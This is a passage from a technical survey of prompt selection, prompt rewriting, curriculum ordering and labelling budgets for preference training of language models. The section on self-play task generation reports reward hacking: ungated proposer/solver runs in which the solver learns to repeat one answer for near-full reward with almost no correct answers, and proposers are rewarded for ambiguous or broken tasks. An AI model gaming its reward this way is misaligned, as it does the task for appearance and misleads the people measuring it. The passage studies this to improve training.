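This argument is weak when there are six responses. Suppose the gap between the best and worst scores is R. The variance is smallest, at R²/12, when the other four scores lie halfway between them, and largest, at R²/4, when three scores lie at each end. So the gaps of two prompts with the same variance can differ by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap and the standard deviation rise and fall almost together. A weak correlation would be surprising if both measures came from the same six scores.

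Weighted sampling may provide a better explanation. Variance grows roughly with the square of the gap, so weighting by variance concentrates the sample on the prompts with the widest spread. In the four-prompt example, it would raise the COBOL prompt's chance of being drawn from 60% to 87%. This could do harm if many prompts with an extreme spread are vague or have useless worst responses. However, taking only the prompts with the widest gaps also concentrates the selection, and that method scored 59.5% after rewriting. Concentration could still be the cause if variance sampling drew a few prompts repeatedly.

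On AlpacaEval, variance was less than a point behind eva's default measure and 1.2 points ahead of uniform choice. Differences between training runs may well explain much of the Arena-Hard result. In the PVar experiments, which selected existing prompts without rewriting them, a variance measure did better than the gap. Neither result settles which measure is better for choosing prompts to rewrite.

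### Using filtered prompts as examples

In Self-RIP, Yu and colleagues generate new prompts by having a model imitate good ones. They first filter WildChat prompts with RIP, then repeatedly show Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight randomly chosen prompts that passed and ask it to write a similar one. They remove new prompts that closely resemble existing ones or mention images and other things a text model can't handle. After the same Llama model answers the remaining prompts, they filter those prompts with RIP.

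Filtering can therefore improve the examples, the finished prompts or both. The table compares these options with the original WildChat prompts.

| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, filtered | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| New, from unfiltered examples | 20,000 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
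| New, from filtered examples | 20,000 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| New, from unfiltered examples, then filtered | 16,261 | 58.3 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| New, from filtered examples, then filtered (Self-RIP) | 18,812 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

Better examples improved all three scores. Filtering the resulting prompts raised the AlpacaEval win rate by another 6.6 points but lowered Arena-Hard by 1.6 and WildBench by 2.3, so the full method is the best of the six only on AlpacaEval. The final filter removed only 6% of the prompts, so its apparent effect on AlpacaEval is remarkably large and should be checked with a repeat run.

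In Self-RIP, the model learns to write requests that it already handles well, because RIP keeps prompts for which even the worst of 64 responses is fairly good. Self-RIP's success suggests that clear prompts can be useful even when they don't target the model's weaknesses.

A failed response can also suggest a new prompt. Suppose the policy answers "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" with a good explanation for physics students. DPO would train the policy to avoid that response, and the effect could spread to requests from physics students. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) adds a second pair in which the prompt suits the rejected response and that response becomes the chosen one, without changing the training method. This works only for some failures, since an answer with wrong facts wouldn't be right for any reader.

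### Finding examples near a reward model's mistakes

Reward models have weaknesses too, and more labels in those areas could correct them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) search a large collection of public preference pairs for areas where the reward model is weak. They select existing pairs rather than write new prompts, but a developer could use the same search to decide what kind of prompts to write.

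People first verify the labels of a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools where needed. The current reward model then predicts the winner of each pair. Let p be the probability it gives to the response that people preferred. The number of similar pairs to retrieve from the unverified collection is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

The process retrieves eight similar pairs when the reward model predicts a preference wrongly, four when it is correct with p = 0.55, and one when it is correct with p = 0.95. An embedding model measures similarity from the conversation and a description of the task, which includes what a good response should do. Language models label the retrieved pairs using verified examples as a guide, and the reward model trains on the results. Liu and colleagues ran eight rounds of this process and accumulated about one million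 pairs. They then extended the dataset to 26 million pairs with automatic checks, and their best 8-billion-parameter reward model beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks.

Those results don't show that searching near errors was responsible. In a single-round test, labels from language models alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, and showing those models similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points. The second figure measures how much the examples helped the labelling models. Testing error-driven search would require comparing the retrieved pairs with an equally large random sample, labelled in the same way.

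The method also needs human labels before it can find any errors. The quality of those labels is especially important because one wrong label on a correct prediction makes the search add eight pairs from an area where the reward model may have no problem.

### People who write prompts for models

Specialists can find weaknesses that neither a reward model nor the policy would reveal. For example, an accountant may know which tax questions have answers that seem obvious but are wrong. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), start-ups now pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

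凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes one such project at Mercor, which sells training data. Several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. The writer the feature follows lost the work within days, when the client's project was cancelled. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals are active on its platform each week.

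None of these reports describes workers whose pay depends on making a model fail. Paying this way would direct effort to the model's weaknesses, but it would also reward trick questions and questions that leave out necessary information, since those make a model fail more reliably than fair questions do. A developer could limit this by paying only if a second specialist, who hasn't seen the ideal answer, answers the question correctly.

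Writers may also have a chatbot write their prompts. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A model-written prompt may still be useful, but it is less likely to contain the specialist knowledge that the developer is paying for.

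### Prompts beyond the reward model and drift between topics

As generated prompts become harder, the reward model may no longer be able to judge the responses. Ye and colleagues kept their reward model fixed and acknowledged that new prompts may fall outside the range of its training data. A scoring mistake then labels the wrong response as preferred and distorts the reward gap that determines which prompts the creator rewrites next. Replacing ArmoRM with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model changed the Arena-Hard result only from 60.1% to 60.3%, so scoring mistakes weren't an obvious problem after one round. Having people label responses to a sample of each round's prompts would show whether they became a problem later.

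Rewriting also changes what the prompts are about. Over successive rounds of eva, the share of mathematics and coding prompts grew. The creator is more likely to choose such prompts because right and wrong answers to them can differ widely in score. Several of the rewriting instructions also call for more reasoning. Scores for coding, mathematics and reasoning gradually improved on MT-Bench, a conversation test. But accuracy on the school problems in GSM8K was 24.6% before eva and 24.3% after it, so more mathematics prompts did not produce a general gain in mathematics.

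Individual prompts can drift even further. In an example from Ye and colleagues, four rewrites turned a request for a distributed transaction manager in C# into a request for a flowchart and a Java program for managing microservices. Keeping 20% of the original prompts slows the drift, and drawing a fixed number of prompts from each topic before rewriting would limit it more directly.

### Collapse when nobody screens the tasks

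Eva trains only the solver, but some systems also train the proposer, which writes the tasks. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gave one small Qwen model both roles and started it with a single instruction, such as to write algebra problems. For mathematics, the solver earns a reward for matching its own most common answer, which substitutes for a known correct answer. The proposer earns a reward if the solver's answers are neither all the same nor all different. Accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations.

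The proposer can earn the same reward for a broken question as for a moderately hard one. The solver's answers to an ambiguous problem vary, so the problem looks suitably difficult. For programming tasks, the proposer writes five tests along with the problem and earns a reward if the solver passes some of them but not all. If one test is wrong, a perfect program passes the other four and the proposer still earns its reward.

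*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such tasks enter training. Qwen3-4B wrote short Python programs as the proposer and predicted what they would print as the solver. In some runs, a gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice, while in others the gate was off. The solver's reward depended on either the true output or agreement among its own 16 answers. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed, judged against either the true output or the one the proposer had claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tiny artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one answer.

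The table gives test accuracy in percent. Before training, the model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the artificial language.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer judged by | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71 | 61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67 | 63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67 | 60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2 | 50 |
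| Off | True output | Claimed output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7 | 18 |

Without the gate, every Python run collapsed. Under the agreement reward, the model learned to repeat one answer, and within about 200 steps it was getting nearly the full reward with almost no correct answers. Runs that rewarded the true output failed because the pool filled with programs whose output could change between executions, so no prediction was reliably correct. The artificial language rules out such programs, and true-output runs in it stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. The conclusion that no reward is sufficient without the gate therefore applies only to tasks that can be ambiguous.

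More careful proposals could even speed up the collapse. When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, Python accuracy fell in fewer steps with a proposer judged by the true output than with one judged by its own claims. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the cleaner programs written by the proposer judged by the true output, which made it easier for the solver to give matching answers.

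They also let a fixed share of invalid programs through the gate, using the agreement reward. With a 5% leak, test accuracy was 66.8%, close to the 67.4% with a strict gate, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was 65.1% with a 20% leak and 0.4% with a 40% leak. An average over several kinds of test did not show this collapse, because it stayed near its starting level even at 40%. In a separate run, a 5% leak that began only after 150 steps led to an accuracy of 48.1% at step 500, against 68.6% without the leak. That is much worse than the result with a 5% leak from the start, so results probably vary a lot between runs.

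Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs passed the strict gate into the pool, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the stored tasks. Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding tasks from outside, so someone still has to collect new prompts.

Preference prompts need a different check, since no program can establish that a request for advice or a poem makes sense. A developer could have people read a sample of each batch and reject requests that are unclear or impossible to answer. Disagreement about which response is better shouldn't count against a prompt, because a request to name a grey cat can be clear even when people prefer different names.

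## Labelling and training in order, from easy to hard

After choosing or writing a set of prompts, a developer still has to decide their order. Researchers call a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard, a curriculum. Preference training can use both a labelling curriculum, which sets the order in which prompts go to labellers over successive rounds, and a training curriculum, which sets the order in which the policy trains on the labelled pairs.

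A labelling curriculum changes which labelled pairs the developer buys. The policy improves between rounds, so a prompt labelled in round three gets different responses from the ones it would have had in round one, and a prompt not reached before the money runs out gets no label. Reordering pairs that are already labelled has neither effect, so it can save labels only indirectly, by getting the same result from fewer pairs.

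Suppose the policy names the capital of Australia correctly 90% of the time in round one and 99% in round three, and solves the domino problem 10% of the time in round one and 40% in round three. The chance that two responses differ in correctness, 2p(1 − p), then falls from 18% to 2% for the capital and rises from 18% to 48% for the dominoes. Labelling the easy prompt in round one and the hard one in round three therefore makes each comparison more likely to contain one right answer and one wrong one. The advantage shrinks if a stronger model can supply a correct domino solution in round one.

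### The argument for starting with easy examples

The idea comes from Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, whose 2009 paper *Curriculum Learning* found that neural networks learned faster from examples arranged from easy to hard than from examples in random order. For preference pairs, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some pairs are harder than others, and the developer can tell which.
2. What the policy learns from easy pairs helps it with hard ones.
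3. The policy keeps what it learned while it trains on the hard pairs.
4. The hard pairs are worth training on once the policy reaches them.

The original curriculum learning proposal adds harder examples to the easy ones instead of replacing them, which guards against forgetting, but several preference curricula drop the easy pairs as training moves to harder ones.

Pairs seem to differ in difficulty. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran DPO 40 times, training each of four models on ten subsets of the data. For each of 300 pairs that the models had not trained on, they recorded the step after which the chosen response's implicit reward stayed clearly higher than the rejected one's. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs.

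Identifying the hard pairs takes more work. Gao and colleagues found that easy and hard pairs overlapped heavily in response length, reward gap and GPT-4 rating gap. Two curricula that both run from easy to hard can therefore order the same pairs quite differently. Most of the disagreement between experiments, though, is about whether the hardest pairs are worth training on at all.

### Labelling in rounds at Meta

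Meta's reports on its Llama models describe large-scale labelling in rounds. For Llama 2 (2023), annotators delivered more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The team retrained the reward model and the chat model as the batches came in. It used newer chat models to write the responses for later batches, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on responses unlike those in its training data. The team also collected more multi-turn conversations over time to make the data more complex.

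Even so, annotators rated a growing share of the pairs as nearly equal, because the improved chat model often wrote two good responses. The practical reason for raising the difficulty is to avoid spending more and more of the money on near ties.

Meta post-trained Llama 3 (2024) in six rounds, making the prompts more complex as the model improved and aiming them at areas where it lagged. It trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. Labelling easy prompts first therefore had an easily overlooked drawback, because Meta soon stopped using those labels to train the policy directly, although they still helped train the reward model.

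Neither report compares rising complexity with a fixed mix of prompts, so the success of the Llama models is weak evidence that the order helped. The same is true of later systems that adjust their prompts as they go, such as eva and the one behind Meta's chat characters. A fair test of a labelling curriculum would give two copies of a model the same prompts and budget. One copy would get its labels in order of difficulty and the other in random order, with fresh responses in every round.

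Some evidence for remeasuring difficulty comes from reinforcement learning. Bae and colleagues' filter worked much better when they kept updating the success rates than when they used the initial ones. Prompts can also be ordered by task instead of difficulty. The ByteDance team that developed Pre-PPO found that training on mathematics and code first helped.

### Curri-DPO

*Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024) applies a curriculum to pairs that already have preference labels. Its method, Curri-DPO, starts with four responses to each prompt, which GPT-4 or people rank from best to worst. It then pairs the best response with each of the other three. The pair with the worst response is easy because the difference is obvious, and the pair with the second best is hard. The policy trains on all the easy pairs, then all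 the medium ones, then all the hard ones.

Suppose four explanations of why the sky is blue score 9, 8, 6 and 2. The easy pair (9 and 2) has a gap of 7, the medium pair (9 and 6) a gap of 3, and the hard pair (9 and 8) a gap of 1. Every prompt appears in every stage, so this curriculum does not order prompts. It also cannot reduce the number of labels needed, since someone has to rank all the responses before training starts.

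Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, point out that the ranking applies only within a prompt. If four attempts at the domino problem score 3, 3, 2 and 1, the easy pair has a gap of 2. The policy trains on it in the first stage, before the sky prompt's medium pair, even though that pair has a gap of 3.

Curri-DPO also replaces the reference model after each stage with the policy trained so far, whereas ordinary DPO keeps the same reference π₀ throughout. This resets all implicit rewards to zero, so every pair returns to a weight of 0.5 in the DPO gradient. A pair whose chosen response was ahead by 3 in implicit reward would go from a weight of 0.05 to 0.5. The policy can also drift further from the original model, because the penalty now applies only to its distance from the new reference.

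Pattnaik and colleagues used Curri-DPO to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, which then scored 7.43 on MT-Bench. Its win rates on three other test sets were between 87.1% and 90.7%, with gains of up to 7.5% over standard DPO. We can't tell from this comparison how much the ordering contributed, because Curri-DPO also uses several pairs from each prompt and keeps updating its reference model.

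The gains do not carry over reliably to translation. *CLewR* (2026) compared Curri-DPO with DPO on translation from English into six languages, using Gemma2-9B. On BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, Curri-DPO scored higher for Catalan, Galician and Italian and lower for Spanish, Portuguese and Romanian. Its average BLEU score was 21.8, against 23.3 for DPO. On COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, it scored higher only for Galician.

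### Ordering by prompt and by pair

A developer can sort pairs by both the complexity of the prompt and how easy the two responses are to tell apart, rather than by the gap between responses alone, which doesn't measure prompt complexity. The table shows how each scheme sorts four invented pairs.

| Prompt | Chosen and rejected responses | Gap | Stage by gap alone | Stage by both axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
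| Capital of Australia | Canberra; Sydney | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| COBOL routine to Rust | A working program; one that does not compile | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Why the sky is blue | Two good explanations, one a little clearer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| COBOL routine to Rust | Two working programs, one with a rare rounding error | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If pairs are ordered only by the gap between their responses, the policy trains on a broken Rust program at the same time as a wrong capital city. Ordering by prompt complexity as well puts the simple prompt with an obvious difference first and the complex prompt with a subtle difference last. The two pairs in the middle have no natural order, so the developer has to decide whether a complex prompt or a subtle difference is harder, and the answer may depend on the model.

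Prompt complexity has a practical advantage over the gap because a developer can estimate it before buying any labels, for instance by counting intent tags. Developers could therefore use it to order labelling as well as training. There is little evidence that this would help. According to Gao and colleagues, Kim and Lee (2024) sorted preference data by prompt length and by a score based on the model's attention, and found no clear benefit from either.

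### Changing the order and nothing else

To show that order matters, an experiment has to use the same pairs equally often and change only their sequence. Kumar and colleagues made this comparison in safety training. They took versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without their built-in safeguards and trained them on pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe.

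They measured difficulty by letting the untrained model answer each prompt and comparing its answer with the two responses in the pair:

m = similarity to the safe response − similarity to the unsafe response

An embedding model supplies the similarities. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, m is 0.3 and the pair is easy, because the model already behaves roughly as it should. If they are 0.4 and 0.7, m is −0.3 and the pair is hard. Unlike Curri-DPO's ranking, this score puts pairs from different prompts on one scale. Computing it requires knowing which response is safe, so it can't guide the labelling.

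The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over three benchmarks of harmful requests and three training runs.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Yi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (standard DPO) | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Easy to hard | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Three stages with new references (Curri-DPO) | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Growing pool | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
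| Three stages, each with a growing pool | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

The first two rows differ only in order. Sorting from easy to hard lowered the average by 4.2 points and improved the results on all nine combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen, the improvement is smaller than the variation between runs of standard DPO, but the effect is probably real because it is consistent across models.

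The growing pool did better on average, but it changes more than the order. At each step, training draws from the easiest part of the data, and that part expands according to a square-root schedule. With c₀ as the fraction available at the start, the fraction available after a share u of training is

c(u) = √((1 − c₀²)u + c₀²)

If c₀ is close to zero, this is about √u. A pair at rank d, where 0 is the easiest and 1 the hardest, joins the pool at u = d². From then on, it is drawn 1/√u times as often as it would be from the full dataset. Over the whole run, this adds up to 2(1 − d) times the usual exposure, so the easiest pairs appear twice as often as usual and the hardest almost never. Over five epochs, a pair in the hardest tenth would be drawn about 0.5 times on average instead of five.

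Using a growing pool therefore partly amounts to dropping hard pairs, which may be why it beat plain sorting so clearly on Qwen. The best method in the table, which Kumar and colleagues call Staged-Competence, combines this reweighting within each third of the data with Curri-DPO's new reference models. Its training curves jump at the start of each stage. Kumar and colleagues attribute the jumps to fresh signal from harder pairs, but resetting every pair's weight to 0.5 could also cause them.

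Staged-Competence also offers some evidence, from single runs, that a training curriculum can save labels. With a random 75% of the pairs from each stage, it matched or beat standard DPO trained on all the pairs, for both Llama and Qwen. With 50%, it did so only for Llama.

Results on general preference data are less consistent. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and got better AlpacaEval results when the pairs with the widest rating gaps came first than when the order was random. Gao and colleagues trained a policy on only the easy pairs, which are the ones most worth keeping, and found that it did about equally well whether they sorted or shuffled them. Because their comparison left out the hard pairs, it doesn't test whether training on easy pairs first prepares a policy for hard ones.

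### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues make the strongest case that selection matters more than order. Recording when DPO learns each pair takes a lot of compute, so they use validation loss instead. They split the dataset in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute each model's DPO loss on the pairs in the half it was not trained on. They do this for three random splits and average the three losses for each pair. This average had a correlation of about 0.93 with the order in which DPO learned the pairs.

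Gao and colleagues then trained four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller Argilla set of about 7,000 pairs. They compared three conditions: all pairs in random order, all pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest 50% or 60%, shuffled. In the sorted runs, performance rose during the easy pairs and fell when training reached the hardest ones. Training on the difficult UltraFeedback pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. The learning rate was tuned for the random order and reused for the other two conditions, so better tuning does not explain the advantage of the easy pairs.

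Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback and trains on it in order. All figures are percentages, and GSM8K tests mathematics.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 54.8 |
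| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 48.8 |

The improvement in conversation is large, but both models became worse at mathematics. Mistral had scored 40.7% on GSM8K before any preference training. Gao and colleagues attribute some of its drop to format, since the model often found the right number but gave it in a conversational style. They also acknowledge that many of the discarded pairs were mathematical. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's GSM8K score to 28.6%.

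### Whether the hardest pairs are wrong or too difficult

Gao and colleagues argue that the main problem with the hardest pairs is that they exceed what the model can learn, not that their labels are wrong. They tested this by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, which did not help. But reversing every label helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong, so the test can't rule out a great deal of mislabelling.

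The examples printed by Gao and colleagues suggest that the hardest pairs include labelling errors. They think two of the three hardest pairs they print are probably mislabelled. In one of these, the task is to decide whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a text, with three possible answers. The rejected response is "Yes." The chosen one is an excited ramble about passports that never picks an option. Mislabelled pairs like this would have a high validation loss, because a model trained on the rest of the data predicts the opposite label. A correct label that reflects an unusual preference would also have a high loss, for the same reason.

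The labels look better near the point where performance starts to fall. The examples there include adding two long numbers and translating Japanese into Filipino, and the explanation that the tasks are too difficult for a small model is much more convincing for these.

It also fits their results with models of different sizes. They trained Qwen-2.5 models on the Argilla pairs from easy to hard and estimated the point at which each performed best. The 3-billion-parameter model peaked after the easiest 64% of the data, the 7-billion-parameter model after 71%, and the 14-billion-parameter model after 81%. On a set of 7,000 pairs, the largest model could therefore benefit from about 1,200 pairs that made the smallest one worse.

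Difficulty rankings partly carry over between model sizes. Sorting by the 3-billion-parameter model's validation loss helped the 7-billion-parameter model, though less than sorting by the larger model's own loss. A developer training several sizes could label one common set and give each model a different cut-off. Validation loss can't be computed without labels, so it can't reduce the cost of labelling a new dataset. But it can help a developer avoid buying many more labels for tasks that the current model can't learn from.

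The results from safety training don't follow this pattern. Kumar and colleagues found that a curriculum helped larger Qwen3 models more. If its main benefit were protecting small models from hard pairs, it should have helped the smallest most. The curriculum, Staged-Competence, lowered harmful responses by 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion, in one run per size. Standard DPO left the larger models less safe, so the curriculum had more to improve.

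### Keeping only the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite of Selective DPO. They use a model that has already had preference training, subtract its implicit reward for the rejected response from its implicit reward for the chosen one, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest differences. Negative differences count as the smallest, so the selection favors pairs where this model prefers the rejected response.

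They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on each selection. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

The hardest tenth of pairs beat a random tenth by about one point on all four datasets. The difference is small, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that hard pairs do serious damage. Qi and colleagues attribute it to the DPO gradient, which gives a pair more weight when the chosen response has little or no lead over the rejected one. This explanation is incomplete, because the small leads were measured with the model that selected the pairs, while the model being trained starts with a lead of zero on every pair.

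The two groups may be calling different pairs hard. Gao and colleagues measure difficulty with copies of the model they are about to train, whereas Qi and colleagues use a separate model with its own training history. A pair that is hard for the separate model may be easy for the model being trained. Qi and colleagues also tested a version of Gao's method at 10% of the data, where it never beat random selection on this measure. But Gao and colleagues had found that keeping only the easiest pairs gives poor results, so 10% is an unfavourable setting for their method.

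### Training differently on near ties

Pang and colleagues accept that hard pairs can do harm under DPO but attribute the harm to the loss rather than the data. They define a hard pair as one whose two responses have similar ratings. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If training halves the probability of the chosen response and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth of its original value, the loss falls even though the model is now less likely to write the better response. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

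The MixDPO method sorts the pairs from the widest rating gap to the narrowest and trains on most of them with DPO. For the last 7,387 of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs, it switches to supervised tuning on the chosen response alone, which directly raises that response's probability.

The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The lower rows change one part of the method at a time.

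| Training | Length-controlled | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| MixDPO, 18,653 pairs treated as hard | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| MixDPO, 30,653 pairs treated as hard | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| MixDPO, difficulty from a reward model | 7.1 | 28.0 |
| MixDPO, hardest tenth swapped with the next hardest | 8.7 | 30.3 |

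MixDPO beat both alternatives on AlpacaEval. In a separate comparison, imitating the near ties gave a better length-controlled win rate than discarding them. MixDPO also avoided the drop in mathematics scores. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 38.5% before preference training, 30.5% after DPO, 28.5% after Selective DPO and 38.5% after MixDPO.

The advantage in conversation is fragile. Every variation in the table lowered the length-controlled win rate below that of ordinary DPO, even the one that only swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with its neighbours. On Arena-Hard, Llama's win rate was 20.4% with DPO and 16.6% with MixDPO, while Mistral's was almost the same with both methods.

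Likelihood displacement may not be the right explanation either. It should be worst when the two responses are nearly the same text, but Pang and colleagues found that pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to have embeddings that were further apart. They suspect the embedding model caused this result, but it may be real, since two quite different answers can easily earn the same rating.

If near ties are best used for imitation, a developer may not need to buy comparisons for them. Supervised tuning uses only the chosen response, and when two responses are almost equally good, it should matter little which one the policy imitates. A cheap check that at least one of them is good might replace the label, though Pang and colleagues did not try this.

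## Better prompts, more prompts or better responses: where a labelling budget does most good

A developer with money for 1,000 labels could look for better prompts, spread the labels over more prompts, or choose more carefully which responses to compare. Researchers who work on prompt filtering tend to favour finding better prompts. Yu and colleagues, for example, conclude that it is better to treat a wide reward gap between responses as a sign of a poor prompt than of a poor pairing.

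To test whether the choice of prompts matters more than the choice of response pairs, one could train the same policy four times with the same method and number of labels. The first run would use random prompts and random pairs. The second would select only the prompts deliberately, the third only the pairs, and the fourth both. Prompts matter more if the second run beats the third, and the fourth shows whether the two gains are additive.

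Yu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on WildChat. They compared the usual best-and-worst pairs with pairs whose rejected response came from the 25th percentile, with and without a filter on the score of the rejected response. The table gives the trained policy's average ArmoRM score on their validation prompts.

| Prompts | Best and worst response | Best and 25th-percentile response |
|---|---|---|
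| All | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| Filtered | 0.188 | 0.187 |

Filtering the prompts helped about four times as much as changing the pairs, and doing both was slightly worse than filtering alone. But the filtered runs had fewer pairs, and so fewer labels, and ArmoRM both selected the data and scored the result. The new pairing also did much better on Arena-Hard and WildBench than on this measure. The experiment compares only one filter with one pairing rule, so a better pairing rule could reverse the result.

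### One label each or several

Simple mathematics underlies the choice between more prompts and more labels per prompt. Suppose a developer wants to know how often users prefer a detailed answer to a brief one. Nearly everyone wants detail on some prompts, and hardly anyone does on others. Let a be the variance between prompts in the share of users who prefer detail, and let b be the variance of a single label on a given prompt, averaged over prompts.

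The average of k independent labels on one prompt has variance a + b/k, because extra labels average out the noise in the labels but not the peculiarities of the prompt. Averaging over m independently drawn prompts divides this by m:

error variance = a/m + b/(mk)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same split for benchmark questions that a model answers several times, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. If the preference rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, a is 1/12 and b is 1/6. With 1,000 labels, the two plans compare as follows.

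| Plan | a/m | b/(mk) | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one label each | 0.000083 | 0.000167 | 0.00025 | 1.6 points |
| 250 prompts, four labels each | 0.000333 | 0.000167 | 0.0005 | 2.2 points |

The second term depends only on the total number of labels, so it is the same in both plans. The first term quadruples when the number of prompts falls to a quarter. So if new prompts are free, one label per prompt is always best.

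New prompts aren't always free. If a new prompt costs as much as c labels, a budget worth B labels pays for B/(c + k) prompts with k labels each. The error variance becomes (a + b/k)(c + k)/B, which is smallest when

k = √(bc/a)

If a specialist writes each prompt for the price of eight labels, the best k is √(2 × 8), or 4. The plan with 1,000 prompts and one label each then costs as much as 9,000 labels. The same money would buy 750 prompts with four labels each, which lowers the standard error from 1.6 points to 1.3. Four labels per prompt beat one whenever a new prompt costs more than two labels. A developer drawing on chat logs should usually spread the labels over more prompts, while one who pays accountants to write tax questions should label each question several times.

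Data on emotion labels support spreading the budget across more items when items are cheap. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studies how well a few people's labels predict those of a whole panel. In its simulations with a fixed budget, spreading labels across items beat concentrating them on fewer in all 15 comparisons, significantly so in 14. Repeated labels also lost value quickly. In one collection, the first additional label on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221.

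The formula describes an average, so it leaves out a benefit of judging several responses to a prompt, which is that the developer can train on the best and the worst. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between best and worst is 1.1 standard deviations with two responses, 2.1 with four and 2.8 with eight. The first few extra responses can therefore make the difference between the two responses in a pair much clearer.

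### Experiments with the same number of labels

For reward models, labelling more prompts seems to help more than labelling more responses per prompt. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems. In some runs they used all 11,000 questions with 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions each. In others they kept 40 solutions per question and used as few as an eighth of the questions. Five solutions to every question and 40 solutions to an eighth of them both come to 55,000 labelled solutions. They then tested how well the reward models picked the best of 4 or 64 answers to new problems. Among training sets of equal size, those with more questions consistently gave better results.

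Adding prompts helped less in reinforcement learning with a finished reward model. Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts, and scores on mathematics and coding rose early, then levelled off while the reward kept climbing. Shen and colleagues got no improvement from adding five million prompts. Prompts used at this stage need no preference labels, so the extra spending is on computing time.

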